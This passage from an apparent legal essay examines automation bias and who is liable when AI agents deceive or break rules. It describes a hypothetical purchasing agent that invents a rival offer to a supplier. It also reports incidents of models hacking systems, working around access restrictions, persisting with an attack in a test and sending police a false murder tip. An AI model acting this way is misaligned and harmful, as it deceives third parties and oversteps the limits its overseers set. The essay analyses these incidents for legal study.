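People can accept a machine's wrong answer out of automation bias without wanting to stay ignorant. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI system's estimates in front of them. The AI improved their performance overall, but it also produced a 7% rate of automation bias, meaning cases in which an expert who had been right alone switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice. Earlier studies in other medical fields had found rates of 6% to 11%.

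The experts had a time limit on half of the images. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger, and the experts relied on the AI more. This gives some support to a defendant who blames a deadline. Experts who were more experienced, or who had been more confident when working alone, relied on the AI less. Those who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more, which is consistent with sincere trust, and sincere trust defeats a finding of willful blindness.

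An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, found much larger effects. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The figures are weak evidence of error rates in hospitals, because no real AI system was involved and the researchers had deliberately used the first ten suggestions to build trust. But the experiment does show that competent specialists can defer to a wrong suggestion even with the evidence in front of them.

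Training in AI does not seem to remove the problem. The randomised trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* compared doctors who received error-free advice from a language model with doctors whose advice contained errors. All of them had been trained in AI and were free to ignore the advice. According to the medical newsletter AI-Rx, diagnostic accuracy was 84.9% in the first group and 14 percentage points lower in the second. Deference to bad advice may not explain the whole gap, because the second group also received less good advice. A third group with no AI would have separated the two effects.

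In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile within seconds. The cadets then received advice from what they were told was an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. In the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to identify the aircraft, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% in a sample of 702 young, university-educated members of the public.

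The cadets also responded to warnings about reliability. They changed their answers 8.5% of the time when told that the adviser had been tested extensively, and 4.6% when told that testing was still under way. The public changed theirs about equally often in both cases. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training explains the cadets' judgment, but the cadets were also much better at the task. In untimed practice they identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, compared with 52% for the public, which is barely better than chance. People who cannot tell the aircraft apart have good reason to take advice, so it is hardly a bias when they follow it.

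Incentives may also affect whether people check AI output. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) notes that many studies reporting automation bias used online workers with no stake in the task. The four studies it found without the bias all had experts doing their own kind of work. But the radiologists and the AI-trained doctors were also doing their own kind of work, and they still followed bad advice. Their mistakes could not harm a patient, so the experiments may overstate how often doctors defer in practice. However, a ward is busier and more distracting than a study, which could make doctors defer more.

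### Looking and deferring, or not looking at all

In most of these experiments, all the participants looked at the evidence, which was the tissue for the pathologists and the picture for the cadets. But the manager never opened the maintenance log, and Feldman, the lawyer in *Flycatcher*, never went to the library that had the databases. Studies of people who misjudge evidence they have examined cannot show why others do not examine it.

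The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants reviewed suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. They corrected fewer of the wrong ones when a correction took extra effort, and also when they had a more favourable view of AI. In court, the uncorrected error would be the same in either case, but the two causes point to different mental states. A person put off by the effort may well have had doubts, whereas someone with a favourable view of AI may have had none.

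The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* similarly reports that people defer more as output becomes harder to verify. It also reports that showing an AI's reasons does not reliably help and can increase trust in wrong answers. This gives some reason to treat skipping a two-minute check as more suspicious than skipping a two-day one.

Surveys suggest that skipping checks is common. In *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for the University of Melbourne and KPMG. About two thirds of the employees who used AI at work said they had relied on its output without evaluating it, and 56% said they had made mistakes at work because of AI. These figures do not separate low-stakes tasks, such as writing a lunch invitation, from high-stakes ones, such as preparing a tax return,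 and people may under-report a habit that embarrasses them.

A defendant might cite such figures to argue that not checking is common practice. In a negligence case, common practice is relevant but not decisive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held tugboat owners liable for lacking working radios, although few tugs carried them, because a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

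The evidence on lawyers consists mostly of court cases rather than experiments. In *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?*, Gultekin-Várkonyi (2026) argues that fluent, human-like text encourages lawyers to rely on it too much. She gives the example of a federal judge in New Jersey who withdrew an entire opinion in July 2025 because it contained fabricated quotations and misdescribed rulings, which shows that the people who judge this lapse can also make it. But court cases include only errors that somebody caught, so they cannot show what share of lawyers fail to check, or why.

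### How lay people judge chosen ignorance

Jurors often decide what a defendant knew, so their intuitions matter. In *Father, don't forgive them, for they could have known what they're doing*, Kirfel, Bunk and colleagues (2023) gave 201 people stories about a chief executive who launches a profitable product, such as a fertiliser, that turns out to harm wildlife. In one story the executive reads a report that fails to mention a study showing the harm. In another the report mentions the study but not its result, and the executive decides not to look it up. In the remaining stories the executive learns of the harm and goes ahead.

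Participants rated the executive's responsibility from 0 to 10. The published estimates imply averages of about 6.2 for the executive who was innocently ignorant, 7.9 for the one who chose not to look and 9.4 for those who knew. Lay people therefore place willful ignorance roughly midway between ignorance and knowledge, whereas the law treats it as knowledge. This partly supports Husak and Callender's view that willful ignorance deserves a lighter punishment than knowledge does. Participants blamed even the innocently ignorant executive a good deal, perhaps because they had already read in the story that the product might be harmful.

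Participants also assumed that the executive who did not look had thought harm more likely. A second experiment, with 395 people, ruled this out by stating in the stories how likely the executive thought harm was. The gap between chosen and innocent ignorance shrank by almost half but did not disappear. Whether the ignorant executive put the chance of harm at 20% or 50% made no clear difference.

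This result should worry anyone who relies on jurors to apply *Global-Tech*, which separates a known risk from a high probability, but it does not prove that jurors would fail. Each participant saw only one of the two percentages, so nobody had to compare them, and neither is clearly a high probability. Participants also rated responsibility, which is a looser idea than guilt. A better test would compare 20% with 90% and include the judge's instructions.

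Kirfel and Hannikainen (2023) came closer to the legal question in *Why blame the ostrich?*, with two studies, modelled on *Jewell*, of a courier who avoids inspecting a suitcase. Participants again treated willful ignorance as falling between ignorance and knowledge. They held it against a courier who suspected involvement in a crime, whether or not the suspicion was reasonable or even true. This is close to the subjective standard, under which a person's suspicion counts against them and their trust excuses them even when it is unreasonable.

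Blame also depends partly on what people infer about character. Kirfel, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2025) report in their review, *A framework for blaming willful ignorance*, that observers take a refusal to look as a sign that the person cares little about others, or would have gone ahead even if they had known. Observers blame people less if finding out would have been burdensome, or if they showed some wish to know. The manager who left the log closed would get little leniency for the burden of checking, because the log was easy to open. A lawyer who asked a chatbot whether its cases were real might get less blame than they deserve, because the question looks like an effort to find out even when it could not have revealed anything.

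In these studies, the story tells participants what the character was thinking. A real jury has to work out what the defendant suspected. Because people tend to infer suspicion from a failure to look, a jury could convict defendants who were merely inattentive. Exley and Kessler's results suggest that this mistake would be common.

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested how lay people judge doctors who accept or reject AI advice. They gave 2,000 American adults a story in which an AI system recommends a treatment, a doctor accepts or rejects it, and the patient is harmed. When the AI recommended standard care, participants blamed doctors less for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it recommended unusual care, rejecting it in favour of standard care did not similarly reduce blame. If jurors think this way, the threat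 of a lawsuit may encourage doctors to accept the AI's advice, and so strengthen the habit that courts want them to resist. The study did not test the effect of checking the advice first, which might well change these judgments.

### Blaming the reviewer or the review step

If attentive experts predictably miss some errors, whoever designed the review may deserve the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish makes the best-known version of this argument in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the human in an automated system can similarly absorb blame for events they had little control over, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

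One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators took this to mean the valve was shut, and much of the early blame fell on them. Another example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude, which years of automation had given them little chance to practise.

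Suppose an insurer has 50 reviewers who each approve or reject 200 AI-written denials a day. If 2% of the denials are wrong and reviewers miss one wrong denial in ten, 20 wrongful denials get through every day. Each reviewer misses one about every two and a half days on average and may never learn of it. The insurer can measure the total and predict next week's. It is therefore aware of a risk that its reviewers may never have thought about, although that doesn't make it willfully blind about any particular patient. If slower or better-designed review would catch most of the errors cheaply, the insurer is closer to recklessness than the reviewers are.

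People usually reply that professionals are paid to resist this lapse. A patient pays for a radiologist's judgment because software can be wrong, and a lawyer's signature would be worth little if fatigue excused a failure to check. The experiments partly support this reply, because more experienced pathologists and radiologists deferred less to the AI. But if very experienced specialists who are looking at the image still miss more than half of the mistakes that the AI suggests, telling specialists to be more careful is unlikely to be enough. The EU's AI Act requires that people who oversee high-risk systems be able to stay aware of automation bias.

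How much blame people deserve depends largely on who controlled the conditions of the review. Schwartz and Feldman chose their tools, had deadlines that a court could extend, and could have looked up a case in minutes. Nobody had designed a bad review step for them, so Elish's argument does little to excuse them. It applies much better to an employee whose company sets the pace, supplies the screen and punishes disagreement, as the plaintiffs in *Lokken* allege UnitedHealth did. A doctor who signs denials in batches falls somewhere in between, because the employer sets up the system but the doctor knows that signing without opening the file is not a medical judgment.

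Finding fault with the designer also need not reduce the user's blame. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. It also criticised Uber's oversight of its drivers and its failure to deal with their "automation complacency", the gradual loss of attention that comes from watching a machine that nearly always works. Prosecutors declined to charge the company. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

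Vasquez was paid to watch the road, and looking at a phone is a worse lapse than a tired reviewer's missed error. But Uber had put one person in a car for hours with almost nothing to do except stay alert, and it could foresee that some drivers would stop paying attention. It would have been fair to hold both responsible, the driver for looking at the phone and the company for a safety system that depended on unbroken attention.

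## When an AI agent acts and nobody reviews the step

Vasquez sat in the car and could watch the road, but many AI agents run with no one in that position. A lawyer who uses a chatbot to draft a brief still has to file it, so a court can ask whether the lawyer read it first. An agent that negotiates with suppliers sends each email as soon as it writes it, so a false one may cause harm before anyone could have read it. A court then has to judge instead the task someone set, the access they granted, the steps they approved in bulk and the logs they ignored.

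### A purchasing agent misleads a supplier

Suppose a company that makes garden chairs uses an AI agent to buy aluminium tubing. The purchasing manager tells it to get the price below $9 a metre, and lets it email suppliers and agree to contracts worth up to $200,000. The agent emails a supplier and falsely claims that a competitor has offered the same tubing for $8.80. The supplier cuts its price from $10 to $8.75 and sells the company 20,000 metres, so the supplier earns $25,000 less than it would have at the old price.

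Negotiators commonly bluff about how much they are willing to pay, but inventing a rival offer can be fraud. In *Kabatchnick v. Hanover-Elm Building Corp.* (1952), the highest court in Massachusetts let a tenant sue a landlord who had obtained a higher rent by falsely claiming that someone else had offered it. If a human buyer at the chair company had knowingly sent the false email, both the buyer and the company would be liable for fraud, because employers are legally responsible for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work.

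The purchasing manager neither wrote nor read the email, and never asked for a lie. But the manager knew that the agent would send about 300 emails a month with nobody reading them, and had seen in a trial that about 1% of the agent's emails mentioned offers that did not exist. Even without the trial, the manager could have learned that agents sometimes mislead people, because Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has published case studies in which agents altered records, hid a code change or mislabelled a transcript.

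### Which fact was the manager blind to?

A prosecutor who alleges willful blindness must identify which fact the manager avoided confirming. If that fact is that this email was false, the manager had reason to put the chance at only about 1%, far below a high probability. Timing is an even bigger problem, because the Model Penal Code's high-probability rule covers only existing facts, and the email did not exist when the manager switched the agent on. The office manager in the bakery case, by contrast, had the finished sentence on a screen and could have compared it with the log.

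The prosecutor could instead argue that the manager was willfully blind to a more general fact, that such agents sometimes make false statements. With 300 emails a month and a 1% error rate, the chance of at least one invented offer in a month is about 95%. But the manager already knew this could happen because he or she had seen it in the trial run. Most fraud charges also depend on a different fact, whether the defendant knew that a particular statement was false.

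Recklessness fits better because it also covers future events. Under the Code, a person can be reckless about a risk that something "exists or will result" from what they do. The manager could expect about three invented offers a month. Many of them would probably have been prevented by one more sentence in the instructions, telling the agent to mention a rival offer only if the company had it in writing. It is hard to think of a good reason for leaving that sentence out. Jurors might still disagree about whether the risk was substantial.

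The manager's other decisions raise different questions, because there was more to check at some moments than at others.

| Decision | What the manager could check at that moment | What the decision might show |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the task | The wording of the instructions | Purpose, if the manager wanted the agent to lie; recklessness, if the manager knew of the risk and set no limits |
| Granting access | Which actions the agent could take without approval | Recklessness, if the manager knew the agent was unreliable |
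| Approving 40 waiting emails with one click | The emails themselves | Willful blindness, if the manager thought one was very probably false and approved them all together to avoid seeing it |
| Ignoring the logs | Emails the agent had already sent | Recklessness about later emails, if the manager suspected that the logs showed a problem |

Willful blindness fits one version of the case well. The supplier phones before the contract is final and asks who made the rival offer. The manager finds no quote in the files, thinks the agent very probably invented the offer, switches off the alerts that would have confirmed this, and signs. When the manager switches off the alerts, the false statement already exists, and the manager believes it is probably false and is acting to avoid finding out. There is also still time to correct the statement, which a party who learns that its earlier statement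 was misleading generally has to do before the deal closes.

The law on dangerous animals draws a similar distinction between a particular event and a general tendency. In an interview for *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026), Jack Nelson, a lawyer and the security chief of a software company, compared AI companies to a tiger owner who leaves the cage unlocked. Tiger owners are liable for the injuries their animals cause even if they lock the cage. Under the traditional rule for dogs, called the scienter rule, an owner is strictly liable only if the owner already knew that the dog had a dangerous tendency. The victim does not have to prove that the owner expected that particular bite. The rule concerns physical injuries, so it would not help the supplier, but it shows that courts can deal with harm from something that has no guilty mind by asking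 what its owner knew about its habits.

### The gap in laws that require intent

When the human buyer lied, the company's liability for fraud depended on the buyer's guilt. If software replaces the buyer, there is no guilty employee, and the replacement doesn't make anyone else guilty. The purchasing manager is in much the same position as a manager whose trusted employee lies without permission. If the manager was not reckless, or if the law in question requires intent, nobody at the company has committed fraud.

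The supplier still has some rights. American statutes on electronic contracts can bind companies to agreements that their software makes, even when no human reviewed the terms. A seller can also usually cancel a contract if the buyer misled it about something important, even innocently. But cancelling is little use once the company has turned the tubing into chairs. Fraud claims, which can bring punitive damages, and criminal punishment both require a culpable mental state.

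The knowledge requirement in England's Fraud Act 2006 is easier to meet, because it covers people who know that what they say "is, or might be" untrue. The purchasing manager knew that the agent's claims might be untrue. But a prosecutor would also have to prove that the manager was dishonest, meant to make a gain or cause a loss through the statement, and counted as having made a statement that the manager never saw.

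Hacking laws leave a similar gap. The main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to people who act knowingly or intentionally. In 2026, several AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. These incidents included a break-in at Hugging Face in July by OpenAI's models. Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, told Tucker that even if an agent acts intentionally, that would be "pretty hard to attribute to the companies".

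Michael Zweiback, a former federal prosecutor, was more optimistic and said the department has statutes it can use against a company that tests its agents recklessly. But the hacking statute's provision on reckless damage applies only to someone who intentionally entered the computer without permission. It would not cover a company that ran a reckless test but never meant its agent to enter anyone else's computer.

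The law professor Gabriel Weil warns that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports this warning alongside the Trump administration's argument that existing liability law will do more than new rules to keep AI companies careful. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, also hopes liability can restrain the companies but thinks the law must change first. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, considers the gaps in the law especially serious for model developers.

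Weil's warning is strongest for crimes that require intent. A person injured by an AI agent can still sue its user or developer for negligence, but has to show that someone was careless.

### A false tip to the police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on October 9, 2026, includes a July 2026 incident that comes close to what Weil describes. In other cases, Claude models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past the limits of a web tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic described the real-world impact as minimal and considered these actions much less serious than the hacking incidents it had reported earlier.

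According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. One page, on a Philadelphia police site, concerned an unsolved murder and included a tip form, which the model filled in. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the message, in which the model claimed to recall someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the site gave no description of the killer.

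The site recorded the tip as spam, and it never reached investigators. The police learned of it only in October, when Anthropic told them, and they called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Under the Model Penal Code, a person commits an offence by pretending to give the police information about a crime while knowing they have none. Pennsylvania has a similar law. A person who typed that message would probably have committed the offence. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that anyone at Anthropic typed it, read it or wanted the model to send it.

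What the staff knew when they set up the test matters more. Their instructions banned purchases, logins, new accounts, the use of personal data and destructive submissions, but did not prohibit the model from filling in and sending forms, according to Anthropic's report, as quoted in Bot Mutiny. The list of prohibitions suggests that someone realised the model might do harm on live websites, which could count against the company. But it also shows that staff tried to prevent some of that harm, which makes conscious disregard harder to prove. Failing to prohibit form submissions looks more like negligence, since anyone who sends a model to random webpages should expect some of them to contain forms.

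Willful blindness seems implausible on these facts, because there is no sign that anyone suspected a false tip and avoided checking. The long delay may show that people were careless, but it doesn't show that they suspected anything.

Because of the disclosure, a company that runs the same test next year, with the same gap in its instructions, will have trouble claiming that the risk never occurred to it. Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. On the day of the disclosure, according to Stanciuc, a White House group told AI companies to report incidents and repair any harm, and said it would not tolerate "delayed notification". A firm duty to search the logs and report the findings would probably shorten such delays more than any rule about mental states, because it would apply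 whether or not anyone suspected a problem.

### Objective standards for people who use agents

One way to close the gap is to stop asking about intent. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue that AI programs create risks but have no intentions in the human sense, so a law that depends on intention might give immunity to everyone who uses them. Where the law would require purpose, knowledge or recklessness of a human, they would ask whether the people who designed, maintained and used the AI acted reasonably. If the law already sets a higher standard, as it does for financial advisers who must put their clients first, the same standard would apply when software does the work.

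They defend this by asking what subjective standards are for. The actual malice rule in libel, for instance, protects political debate, but software has no freedom of speech to protect and cannot be frightened into silence. The argument is convincing for deciding whether a company should pay for harm. It is weaker for crimes, because the person who would go to prison over an agent's hacking is human, and fear of prison could discourage useful work as well as careless work.

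In the tubing case, an objective standard would give the supplier a good argument, since a reasonable company would have limited what the agent could say about rival offers. But suppose the company wrote that limit into the instructions, tested the agent thoroughly and read a sample of its emails every week, and the agent invented an offer anyway. The company would have acted reasonably and would owe nothing in negligence, although it would have had to pay if a well-trained human buyer had told the same lie.

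This conflicts with Ayres and Balkin's own principle that replacing a human agent with an AI one should not lower anyone's duty of care. But their second approach would have courts presume, "where necessary", that an AI program intends the foreseeable consequences of what it does. It is foreseeable that a supplier will lower its price when it hears of a cheaper offer, so a court could treat the email as deliberate deception and hold the company liable as if an employee had lied.

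The presumption and the reasonableness test give opposite results for the careful company, and the words "where necessary" do not settle which should apply. The presumption seems fairer for compensation, because the company keeps the $25,000 it saved. But it would be a poor basis for convicting the manager, who may have done everything a sensible person would.

### What the agent's records can prove

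In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose keeping the mental states the law already uses and looking for better evidence of them. In their main example, a user asks an agent called CreatorBot for a report on market trends. CreatorBot sets up several other agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. Nobody can sue the software, and the request is too general to show that the user knew about the copying or was willfully blind to it.

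Mukherjee and Chang also think the user would escape vicarious liability, which in copyright law requires the right and ability to supervise the copying. This is doubtful if the user could have made the agent ask for approval before each download, since someone who chooses not to supervise may still be able to.

One proposal is that courts examine how the system operated, using the goals it pursued as a proxy for intent, its predictions as a proxy for foresight, and its safety controls as a proxy for the standard of care. A diagram would then show how the developer, the companies that adapted and deployed the system, and the user each contributed to the harm.

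Suppose the purchasing agent's log contains a prediction that the supplier will lower its price if it hears of a rival offer. Suppose the settings also show that the purchasing manager switched off a filter for unsupported claims in March because it slowed negotiations. The decision to switch off the filter is good evidence, because the manager made it and a court can ask why. The prediction is evidence of what the manager foresaw only if the manager read the log.

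In a test that illustrates the same difficulty, Anthropic researchers edited the transcript of an earlier hacking incident to make it clearer that the setting was real. Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real-world harm but still attacked. A human who did this would look reckless, but the model's words are not evidence that any employee foresaw the harm at the time of the original incident.

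Operational agency could help courts find the people who set permissions, removed controls or ignored test results. If none of them suspected anything, the evidence will confirm that the law has a gap, but courts cannot use it to close that gap.

### Can software intend anything, or owe anyone a duty?

In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay argue that Ayres and Balkin give up on intent too quickly, because legal intent never simply described what goes on in someone's mind. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a man claimed he had agreed to sell his farm only as a joke, but a Virginia court held him to the sale because his words and conduct looked serious. Courts also find that corporations intended or knew things, sometimes by adding together what several employees knew. Gervais and Nay think a court should ask whether treating an AI agent's conduct as intentional would serve the purpose of the particular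 legal rule. The court would then attribute that conduct to a human or a company, without making the AI a legal person.

In one experiment, an AI agent had to build a piece of server software despite missing components, blocked files and other faults. In 50 trials the agent never changed its goal, even when it gave up. It rarely repeated a failed command and usually tried another method. Courts often treat this kind of persistence in people as a sign of purpose.

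In the experiment, the agent kept to its assigned task, but no obstacle tested whether it would deceive someone or break a law to finish. The result may be more useful for thinking about the people who assign tasks. If agents reliably look for another way when the first one fails, a manager who knows this should expect an agent with a price target to try methods that nobody suggested. Fortune reports that Anthropic described most of the behaviour it disclosed in October as persistence, in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping.

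On the tubing contract, Gervais and Nay disagree with Ayres and Balkin less than they seem to, because both articles would let a court treat the invented offer as intentional and make the company pay. Gervais and Nay's account is harder to apply to crimes. *Lucy* protected a buyer who had reasonably relied on appearances, whereas a fraud conviction condemns the defendant for dishonesty. Gervais and Nay mention willful blindness as another example of the law's flexibility about intent, but that doctrine still requires a real person who believed that something was highly probable.

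Other scholars deny that an AI agent is an agent in the legal sense. Mik (2026), in *A Warning on Agentic AI*, endorses the view of Deborah DeMott, who led the drafting of the standard American summary of agency law. DeMott regards such software as an instrument that a developer creates and a user deploys, however independently it operates. Adrian McCullagh, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *McCullagh on Silicon Agents* (2026), reaches a similar conclusion about the law in Britain, Australia and the United States, arguing that software cannot give legal consent or take on a duty of loyalty.

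The classification matters to the supplier because the company answers for the purchasing agent's lie, however careful the company was, if the agent is like an employee. If it is a tool, like a forklift truck, the supplier normally has to prove that the company used it carelessly. DeMott seems right about the current law, but the tool rule may still be a bad one for software that can generate its own sales claims. Jason Allen and Florian Gamper take a position between the two. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Allen & Gamper on Artificial Intelligence, Liability and Agency* (2026), they reject both legal personality for AI and the idea that it is a mere tool, and insist that a person or an organisation must ultimately be liable.

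Another proposal is to give agents legal duties of their own. A company is usually liable for an employee's wrong because the employee broke a duty. Software has no legal duties, so it cannot commit a wrong that the company would be liable for. Courts could avoid this problem by asking whether the agent's act would have been unlawful if a human had done it. This test works well enough for the invented offer and the false tip, since people do both.

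LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* calls this the Fictive Approach and argues that it will become strained as agents do things no human can, such as erasing their own memory or letting other models inspect their internal activity. Suppose the purchasing agent deletes its only record that no rival offer exists, then tells the supplier it believes there is one. A juror would find it very hard to say whether a human who did the same would be lying, because no human can do it.

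An actual duty could avoid this puzzle. A legislature might forbid purchasing agents to mention an offer unless they hold a record of it. An agent that broke the rule would pay nothing, but the breach would give the supplier a claim against the company. The benefit depends on the wording of the duty. If it only forbade agents to deceive people "knowingly", courts would again have to decide what software knows.

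### Crimes committed through an innocent agent

Criminal law already has a doctrine for people who commit crimes through someone who is not guilty. In *R v Michael* (1840), a mother who intended to kill her baby gave a nurse a bottle of laudanum, a preparation of opium, and told her it was medicine for the baby. The nurse left the bottle on a mantelpiece, and her five-year-old son gave some to the baby, who died. The mother was guilty of murder, even though the poison reached the baby in a way she had not planned.

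The same reasoning would make a purchasing manager guilty if the manager wanted the supplier deceived and left the AI agent to think of the lie. Courts may not need the innocent-agent doctrine here, because a person who deliberately uses a machine to commit a crime commits it directly. The Model Penal Code's version of the doctrine also refers to an innocent "person", which software is not.

Innocent agency does not apply to the manager who only wanted cheap tubing, because the doctrine connects a guilty mind to an act that someone else carried out, and this manager had no guilty mind. The two managers might also have typed the same instruction, and the experiment by Köbis and colleagues suggests that people may be more willing to ask for dishonesty when they can leave the details to a machine. A court would therefore have to look for evidence beyond the instruction of what the manager wanted.

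Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, considers agents that hire humans. A website called RentAHuman already lets agents advertise jobs, and one listing was for someone to meet the agent's user outside a club in Barcelona with a cold Pepsi. If the errand were part of a crime, the hired person's guilt would depend on what they knew. Willful blindness fits this person much better than it fits the user. Someone who accepts $300 from an agent to carry a locked case across a border, suspects drugs and deliberately doesn't ask is in nearly the same position as Jewell.

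Krook proposes holding users who set a lawful goal strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, and creating offences for people who knowingly bypass an AI system's safeguards. Punishing the second group seems sensible because they made a deliberate choice. Strict criminal liability for ordinary users goes too far. A court could convict someone who asked an agent to find a cheap flight, merely because most people know that agents sometimes break rules. A recklessness offence would be fairer, since it could cover a user who had seen the agent use a stolen password and gave it the same job again without new limits.

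Krook also considers an anonymous user. Seán Boddy and co-authors, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Boddy et al. on a Charter of the AI Forest* (2026), describe a liability gap that arises when the person or company behind an agent is hidden. They find the gap even more worrying when nobody is behind the agent. The tubing supplier at least knows which company bought its tubing. If the agent had no traceable owner, the supplier would have nobody to sue, whether a court called the false offer careless, intentional or a breach of the agent's own duty.

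## What developers know, avoid measuring and warn about

The developer of an AI model is usually easy to identify, but it can be hard to establish what the company knew. A company has no mind of its own, and the facts about a model are spread across engineers, test results and unread logs. Some of those facts can be discovered only if the company decides to run a test.

### How a company knows something

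American law generally treats what an employee knows as known to the company if it concerns the employee's job. If an engineer finds that a model invents drug doses, the developer counts as knowing it too, even if the engineer tells nobody. English criminal law has traditionally been narrower. In *Tesco v Nattrass* (1972), the House of Lords considered only the people who directed the supermarket chain, and a shop manager was not one of them. In 2023 Parliament extended the rule to senior managers for economic crimes.

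A company's knowledge is harder to establish when no single employee knows enough. Suppose one engineer knows that a new agent looks for ways around any restriction that stops it finishing a task. Another engineer, who has never spoken to the first, knows that the agent's supposedly sealed test network has a route to the internet.

The First Circuit, a federal appeals court, allowed a jury to add such facts together in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). A customer had repeatedly withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash by handing a teller several smaller cheques at once, and the bank had not reported the withdrawals as the law required. The trial judge told the jurors that if one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement and another employee knew a second part, the bank knew both. The appeals court approved this instruction because companies divide knowledge among their staff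 and could otherwise plead ignorance whenever employees failed to talk to each other.

This doctrine of collective knowledge remains contested. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused to let the government use it to prove knowledge under the False Claims Act. The refusal seems right for laws that require a culpable mind. The two engineers' combined knowledge shows what the developer could have worked out, which is a good argument for negligence, but neither engineer suspected that the agent would escape. If a manager had kept the two teams apart so that nobody would make the connection, the manager's own suspicion would provide the culpable state of mind that the engineers lacked.

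### Companies that run on algorithms

The law professor Mihailis Diamantis argues in *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020) that companies will escape liability as software takes over decisions from employees. He proposes that the law sometimes treat a company as knowing the information on its servers and intending what its automated systems decide. The idea comes from philosophers who think a person's mind can include outside aids, such as a notebook where a forgetful man looks up addresses. Perrier's formula for corporate knowledge draws on the same philosophy.

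The comparison works well for a customer database that a company uses all day, but badly for a developer's logs, which may hold billions of conversations. Unlike the forgetful man's notebook, most of the logs are never read. If the law treated every line as something the developer knows, it would hold developers responsible for information that no human or program had ever used.

Diamantis's later article, *Employed Algorithms* (2023), avoids some of this difficulty. It would treat an algorithm as a company's employee if the company has substantial control over it and benefits substantially from it. An agent that a developer runs in its own tests would probably qualify, so the developer would be responsible for a break-in by the agent much as if an employee had done it. The proposal is harder to apply to a model that a customer runs, because the developer and the customer share the control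 and the benefits.

### The incentive not to test

If a developer is liable only for dangers it knows about, testing can expose it to liability. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that its medical chatbot recommends dangerous doses. A test that would settle the question costs $1 million. Correcting the fault would cost $10 million, and leaving it uncorrected would do $40 million of harm. On average, testing and any correction cost $4 million and prevent $12 million of harm, so the test is worth running. But the liability rule determines whether the developer has a financial reason to run it.

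| When the developer has to pay for the harm | Expected cost without a test | Expected cost of testing and correcting |
|---|---|---|
| Only if it knew of the fault | $0 | $4 million |
| If it was careless not to test | $12 million | $4 million |
| If it was careless, but victims can prove only a quarter of their losses | $3 million | $4 million |

An injured patient can normally sue for negligence, so the first row overstates the problem for ordinary compensation. It is more accurate for fraud, punitive damages and crimes that require knowledge. The last row matters because victims have no test results to use if the developer never tested. They must show what a test would have found, and if that is difficult enough, not testing becomes cheaper for the developer even under a negligence rule.

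The plaintiff in *Winters v. OpenAI* cites the company's own research against it. According to ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care*, Winters suffered a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the lungs, in July 2025, and doctors attributed it to long immobility from following ChatGPT's advice. The complaint cites OpenAI's system card, a document describing a model's tests and risks, which had acknowledged unresolved risks of "anthropomorphism and emotional overreliance". Winters argues that this put the company on notice.

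Winters would have had less to quote if the developer had never studied overreliance. But the system card is limited evidence of what the developer knew, because finding that some users may become too attached to a chatbot is very different from finding that it gives dangerous advice about immobility. If courts treat the two findings as equivalent, developers will have a reason to make their system cards vaguer.

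### When declining to test is willful blindness

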